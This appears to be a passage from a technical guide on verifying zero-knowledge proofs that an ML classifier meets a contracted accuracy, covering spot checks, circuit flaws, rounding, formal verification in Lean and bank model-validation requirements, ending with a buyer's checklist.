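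A late proof guarantees slightly less. It shows that the supplier has a model matching c that gives this reply to this image, but not that the server used that model at the time. This hardly matters for a classifier with fixed rounding rules, because the committed model would have given the same reply.

Proving every reply usually takes too much computation. Proving a reply with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the graphics-card time of an ordinary run, so proving one reply in a hundred would nearly double the total, and proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 10%. The customer must receive the replies before choosing which ones the supplier has to prove, since a supplier who knew the choice in advance could use the right model for those alone.

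Kang and colleagues back these checks with deposits. In a round of 10,000 predictions at 17 cents per proof, the customer deposits $3,400 and the supplier at least as much. The customer can contest any predictions before the round ends. If the supplier proves them, the customer pays twice the proving cost, which is $34 for 100 predictions. If the supplier can't, it loses its deposit. If 1% of replies are false, a random check of 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, so a supplier who cheats in every round is likely to be caught soon.

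In this scheme the customer deposits a hash of each image and reply with the escrow service. The supplier should sign the replies or check those hashes immediately, because a dishonest customer could otherwise deposit a made-up reply and contest it.

South and colleagues propose a reward for customers who expose a false reply. If a proof costs c dollars and the customer checks a random share p of the replies, they suggest a reward of c/p, which is $17 for 17-cent proofs and a 1% share. This reward covers the customer's costs only if at least 1% of the replies are false. If one reply in a thousand is false, the customer needs an average of 1,000 checks, costing $170, to find one. A much smaller reward would be enough to deter cheating, because a supplier saves at most a hundredth of a cent by faking a prediction, while a 1% chance of losing $17 is an expected loss of 17 cents.

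### Updates

Every update, even to a single weight, produces a new commitment, so the supplier needs a new accuracy proof on images drawn after that commitment. The pool's 56 samples are enough for more than four and a half years of monthly updates.

The old model should stay in service until the new proof is ready. The supplier then announces the new commitment and the date of the switch, and customers check replies from before that date against the old commitment and later replies against the new one. Without an announced date, a supplier could blame any failed check on a recent update.

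An updated model needs a new test even if the supplier proves how it made the update. *VeriLoRA* (2025), first called zkLoRA and easily confused with ZKLoRA, proves that someone carried out LoRA training as declared, without revealing the model or the training data. A customer could use it to confirm that an update followed an agreed procedure. But correct training on poor data can still lower the accuracy, and the customer needs fresh test images to measure the drop.

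## Check a proof you have been given

Suppose the supplier of the image classifier sends the buyer 55 proofs, each covering 32 of the 1,760 test images, and the checking program accepts all of them. The buyer now knows that the statement they prove is true, but still has to check whether it is the statement in the contract.

The buyer should compile the checking program from public source code, because a program from the supplier could print "accept" for any file. The buyer can quickly test the program by changing the threshold in the last proof's public input from 1,605 correct answers to 1,604 and checking the proof again. The program must reject the altered file, even though a model that reaches 1,605 also reaches 1,604, because a proof is valid only for the exact public input the supplier used. If the program accepts the file, the proof is not tied to a particular threshold.

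### Comparing the proof with the contract

The verification key determines which circuit the program checks. In most systems, the same source code, public parameters and software version always produce the same key. The buyer can therefore rebuild the key from the agreed code, using the agreed software version, and compare it with the one supplied. If they differ, the supplied key could belong to a circuit with the answers built in.

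The buyer cannot rebuild the key if the circuit contains the secret weights. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) designed proofs for American bank examiners in *ZK-SR117*, and their software builds the weights into the circuit. They acknowledge that a valid proof then shows only that some circuit made from some weights produced the result, and that the proof fits the examiner's key. They propose a separate commitment to the weights but have not yet built it. The classifier already has such a commitment, c, so the buyer should check that c is in the public input of all 55 proofs.

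If the proof system needs a trusted setup, anyone who kept the secret from that setup can forge proofs. A supplier who generated the parameters alone could prove a perfect score for any model. The buyer should check that the hash of the parameter file matches the one from a public setup that had many independent participants. Systems built on hash functions, like FlashProve, generally need no trusted setup. But Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) warn in *SoK*, a study of security flaws in zkSNARK systems, that some projects compress these proofs by wrapping them in a second proof that does need one. The buyer should therefore ask whether the outermost proof needs a trusted setup.

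The commitment c has to be older than the test sample, or the supplier could have fitted the model to the images. A date that the supplier writes into the file doesn't prove this. The buyer has a record of receiving c before sending the random number b for the draw, but an auditor a year later can't rely on that exchange, since the two parties could have invented both random numbers afterwards. The auditor needs a dated public record of c and a sample drawn with a later value from a public random beacon. The contract should also specify in advance which beacon value will be used. Uddin and colleagues point out that an examiner who can choose the moment could watch the beacon and order the test when its value favours a particular bank.

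The buyer next recomputes the 1,760 positions from the seed, checks the openings against the test pool's root, and compares the opened images and labels with the public input. The root also needs a date showing that the pool was fixed before the draw. Uddin and colleagues found this gap in their own protocol, which drew random rows from a bank's records. The bank had not committed to those records, so it could have removed awkward ones before the draw and still produced a valid proof.

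The buyer's software also has to reject invalid values in the public input before it checks the proof. For example, the toy classifier's circuit does not check that a label is 0 or 1, because the labels are public. If a label were 2, the formula m = 1 − p − y + 2py would give 2 whenever the model predicted class 1, so one image would count as two correct answers.

A proof should be tied to one transaction. Otherwise, a second firm could copy the folder and present it to another buyer who accepts the same test pool. That firm could not deliver the weights, but it might collect a deposit or sell access to a different model. The supplier can prevent this by including a hash of the contract in the public input. The buyer should repeat the one-digit test on this hash, because some proof systems accept any value for an input that no constraint uses.

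Finally, the proofs have to cover 1,760 different images. The folder's 55 batches of 32 fit exactly, but 18 batches of 100 would leave 40 places to fill with dummy images. If the circuit counted those as correct, the supplier would need only 1,565 correct answers on real images, and a model with 89% accuracy would pass more than half the time. The total can also overflow, as it did after a few thousand rows when Uddin and colleagues added up all their rows in one circuit. They switched to separate proofs of 1,024 rows, so the examiner has to add up the counts and check that no proof is missing.

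### When the circuit lacks an equation

A proof can pass all of these comparisons and still be worthless if its circuit has too few equations. Such a circuit, called under-constrained, accepts values the intended computation would never produce.

The step that counts correct answers is an easy place to make this mistake. The toy classifier's formula for a match works only for two classes. With ten classes, a programmer might write p for the predicted class, y for the label and m for the match, and use two equations:

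- e = p − y
- m = 1 − e · h

The supplier provides the number h. If the prediction is right, e is 0 and m is 1, whatever h is. If the prediction is wrong, an honest supplier sets h to 1/e, which makes m equal to 0. For example, if the model predicts class 7 and the label is 4, e is 3. Modulo 1,009, h is then 673, because 3 · 673 = 2,019, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,009.

The supplier does not have to set h to 673. If h = 0, m becomes 1 and the wrong prediction counts as correct. In a real circuit with a large prime, the supplier could even choose h so that one wrong prediction adds 1,605 to the total.

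Adding a third equation, e · m = 0, fixes this. If e is 3, the only solution is m = 0, and the second equation then forces h to be 673. If e is 0, m is 1 as before. The new equation adds only 1,760 constraints for the whole test.

The supplier's software always computes h correctly, so the scores come out right and ordinary testing will not reveal the missing equation. An auditor has to try to cheat, for example by taking the values from a real run, setting h to 0 for a wrong prediction, adjusting m and the total to fit, and checking that the circuit rejects the result.

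### How common such flaws are

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws in zkSNARK systems from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers between 2018 and 2024.

| Where the flaw was | Flaws | Flaws that let a false statement pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 99 | 94 |
| Proving and checking software | 23 | 17 |
| Software around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compilers that turn code into circuits | 6 | 2 |
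| Total | 141 | 124 |

Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 left the circuit under-constrained. The most common cause, in 34 cases, was translating ordinary program logic into equations incorrectly. In another 25 cases, the circuit did not restrict its inputs, and in 14 the programmer computed a value but wrote no equation for it.

These figures show where auditors found flaws, but they don't measure how likely a given circuit is to have one. The data come mostly from blockchain projects, and many of the reports include no working attack. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on such a system when they wrote, though they note that zero knowledge can make attacks hard to detect.

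Sixteen of the flaws were in the programs that check proofs. A common mistake is to leave one of the supplier's messages out of the hash that produces the random numbers. The supplier can then change that message after learning the numbers. The order of steps in Artemis is meant to prevent this.

Software can search for missing constraints, but only 5 of the 75 audits that reported zkSNARK flaws used tools made for this purpose. Many of these tools work with only one circuit language, and some are slow at arithmetic modulo a large prime. Another defence is to accept a result only if two different systems produce it. For the classifier, a second run on secure hardware would take little computation, and a cheating supplier would then need both a flaw in the circuit and a way to break the chip.

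### Rounding can break a certificate

A proof can also go wrong when the circuit has every equation it needs, because the equations describe rounded numbers. In *Azkaban*, Baluta and colleagues (2026) found this gap in earlier zero-knowledge systems that certify properties of neural networks, such as robustness and fairness.

A robustness certificate guarantees that no small change to an image will change the predicted class. Nobody can test every change, so one method calculates a range for each neuron's output and checks that the predicted class stays the same even in the worst case. The mathematics usually assumes exact numbers, but a circuit has to round them, and the fixed-point numbers used in proofs lose more precision than ordinary floating-point numbers.

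Suppose the correct class leads the next one by 1 − 0.34x, where x can be anything from 0 to 3. At x = 3 the lead is −0.02, so the class can change. A circuit that rounds 0.34 to 0.3 calculates a worst-case lead of 0.1 and issues the robustness certificate, so the proof is valid even though the network is not robust.

Azkaban uses ranges that allow for the rounding. In the example, it would treat the weight as anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4, get a worst case of −0.2, and reject the network. This caution means it can also reject networks that are in fact robust. It is up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system for proving individual fairness, which means that a model treats similar people similarly.

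An accuracy proof for a quantised model does not have this problem. It covers only the 1,760 images that the circuit processed, and the rounding is part of the model the buyer will receive. Rounding matters again if the supplier advertises the floating-point version, or if the buyer also wants a certificate for untested images.

Rounding can also affect the score. If the circuit stores accuracy as a fraction in steps of 1/256 and rounds down, the required 1,605 out of 1,760 becomes 233/256. A score of 1,602 rounds to the same fraction, so a supplier could pass with three fewer correct answers than required. The circuit should compare whole counts instead.

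### Proofs about the checking program

Because so many flaws are in the software, some developers now prove mathematically that their checking programs or circuits are correct. They often use Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers, which are programs that check proofs. Pogorelec reports that one is a fast C++ program for everyday use and the other is a slow Lean program that serves as a reference. The team proved in Lean that the reference verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. A buyer can check all the proofs with the C++ verifier and a few random ones with the Lean verifier, and should use the Lean verifier for any disputed proof.

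Anthropic warns that the published paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not match exactly. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper's claims, and the release includes an interactive tool to help. The program that makes the proofs is not formally verified. This matters less to the buyer, because a faulty prover cannot get a false statement past a correct verifier, but a faulty prover could leak the weights. Chaliasos and colleagues found three flaws that leaked secrets, all in proving and checking software, so a supplier has good reason to pay for an audit of the prover.

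A computer alone cannot compare the Lean statement with the claim. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, such code is good evidence, but readers need to run some tests first if AI wrote it. An auditor should also look at the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof, because Lean can prove anything if one of them is false. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, by listing what they assume and what they prove, and found four explicit axioms.

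Formal verification has found mistakes in practice. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) examined a proof system that the company StarkWare was still developing. It showed that the circuit needed more range checks and that its table lookup method, which compares two sums of fractions, had too small a security margin. StarkWare changed the design. The final theorem still assumes that the Lean model matches StarkWare's code.

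*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar result at Succinct, the company behind SP1. The AI model Claude wrote Lean proofs for one of Succinct's research papers, and this exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. The paper described one protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge, but the protocol could leak a tiny amount of information, and its guarantee held only against verifiers who follow the rules. Comparing the Lean and English statements side by side made the reviewers' work much easier.

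A buyer can also look for a circuit with verified parts. Axiom's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* reports Lean proofs that two hash circuits include every necessary constraint for any input. A circuit that recomputes a SHA-256 commitment to the classifier's weights could reuse such a part. The step that counts correct answers is specific to each contract, so the parties will probably have to verify it themselves, but it is short enough to read line by line.

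### From an examiner's requirements to a proof

In a regulated industry, the person checking the proof has to satisfy regulations as well as a contract. American banks follow guidance called SR 11-7, which requires them to show that their models are sound and that independent reviewers have checked them. Uddin and colleagues translated SR 11-7 and a parallel bulletin from another bank regulator into nine statements that a bank could prove or sign.

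| Requirement | What the bank would show | Built and tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | The model does well enough against an approved type of model | no |
| Predictions match outcomes | The calibration error is below a limit | yes |
| Stability | Small changes to the inputs hardly change the output | no |
| Fair lending | The gap between groups is below a limit | yes |
| No drift | Fresh data resemble the validation data | no |
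| Independent validation | A separate reviewer signed | no |
| Documentation | Hashes link the versions of the model, data and limits | no |
| Power to challenge the model | Nobody has revoked the approval | no |
| Clean data | All rows satisfy the published cleaning rules | yes |

Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. If a lender's model is well calibrated, about 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% chance of default should default.

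For the test, Uddin and colleagues used a simple model with four inputs, such as income and loan amount, on 32,768 American mortgage applications from 2022. They split the applications across 32 proofs. Each proof took under 4 seconds for the fairness gap and about 15 seconds for the calibration error. The fairness gap was within 0.0029 of its value on all the held-out data.

The clean-data requirement comes from a mistake in the mortgage records, where special codes that looked like extreme numbers distorted the fairness gap and disrupted the proving. Uddin and colleagues fixed this with a published cleaning rule that an examiner can inspect. Without such a rule, a bank could produce a valid proof of a misleading figure.

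Other requirements concern people, and cryptography can do little about them. A signature shows that someone with a separate key signed the report, but not that this person reviewed the model properly. Uddin and colleagues consider sham independent reviews arguably the most important failure of bank supervision in practice. Their system can only permanently record who signed what and when. Likewise, no proof about the classifier can show that the auditor who approved the circuit read it carefully.

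### The checklist for the running example

The buyer should have the circuit audited before the draw, because any change to it requires new keys and new proofs. The remaining checks happen when the folder arrives. Some failures are easy to repair, but a late commitment invalidates the whole test.

| Check | What the buyer does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Confirm that ties lose, that range checks and e · m = 0 are present, and that false values fail | Correct the circuit and make new keys; the supplier can keep c |
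| Checking program | Compile it from public code and try a threshold of 1,604 | Use another program; if the circuit ignores the threshold, correct it |
| Verification key | Rebuild it from the agreed source code | Check the software version, then ask for new proofs |
| Setup | Compare the parameter file with the public one | New proofs with public parameters |
| Commitment | Find the same c in all 55 proofs, with a record older than the draw | If c is late, draw a new sample; if one proof has a different c, replace it |
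| Sample | Recompute the 1,760 positions and check the openings against the pool's root | New proofs on the right images |
| Labels | Compare them with the opened labels and confirm that each is a valid class number | Correct the public input and ask for new proofs |
| Threshold | Find the whole number 1,605 in the last proof | New last proof |
| Transaction | Recompute the hash of the contract and find it in all 55 proofs | New proofs with the right hash |
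| Count | Confirm that there are 55 batches of 32 with no repeated image, and that the running total starts at 0 and links each batch to the next | Replace the faulty batch and all later ones |
| Proofs | Run the program on all 55 | Reject the claim unless the supplier can send valid proofs for the same c and sample |
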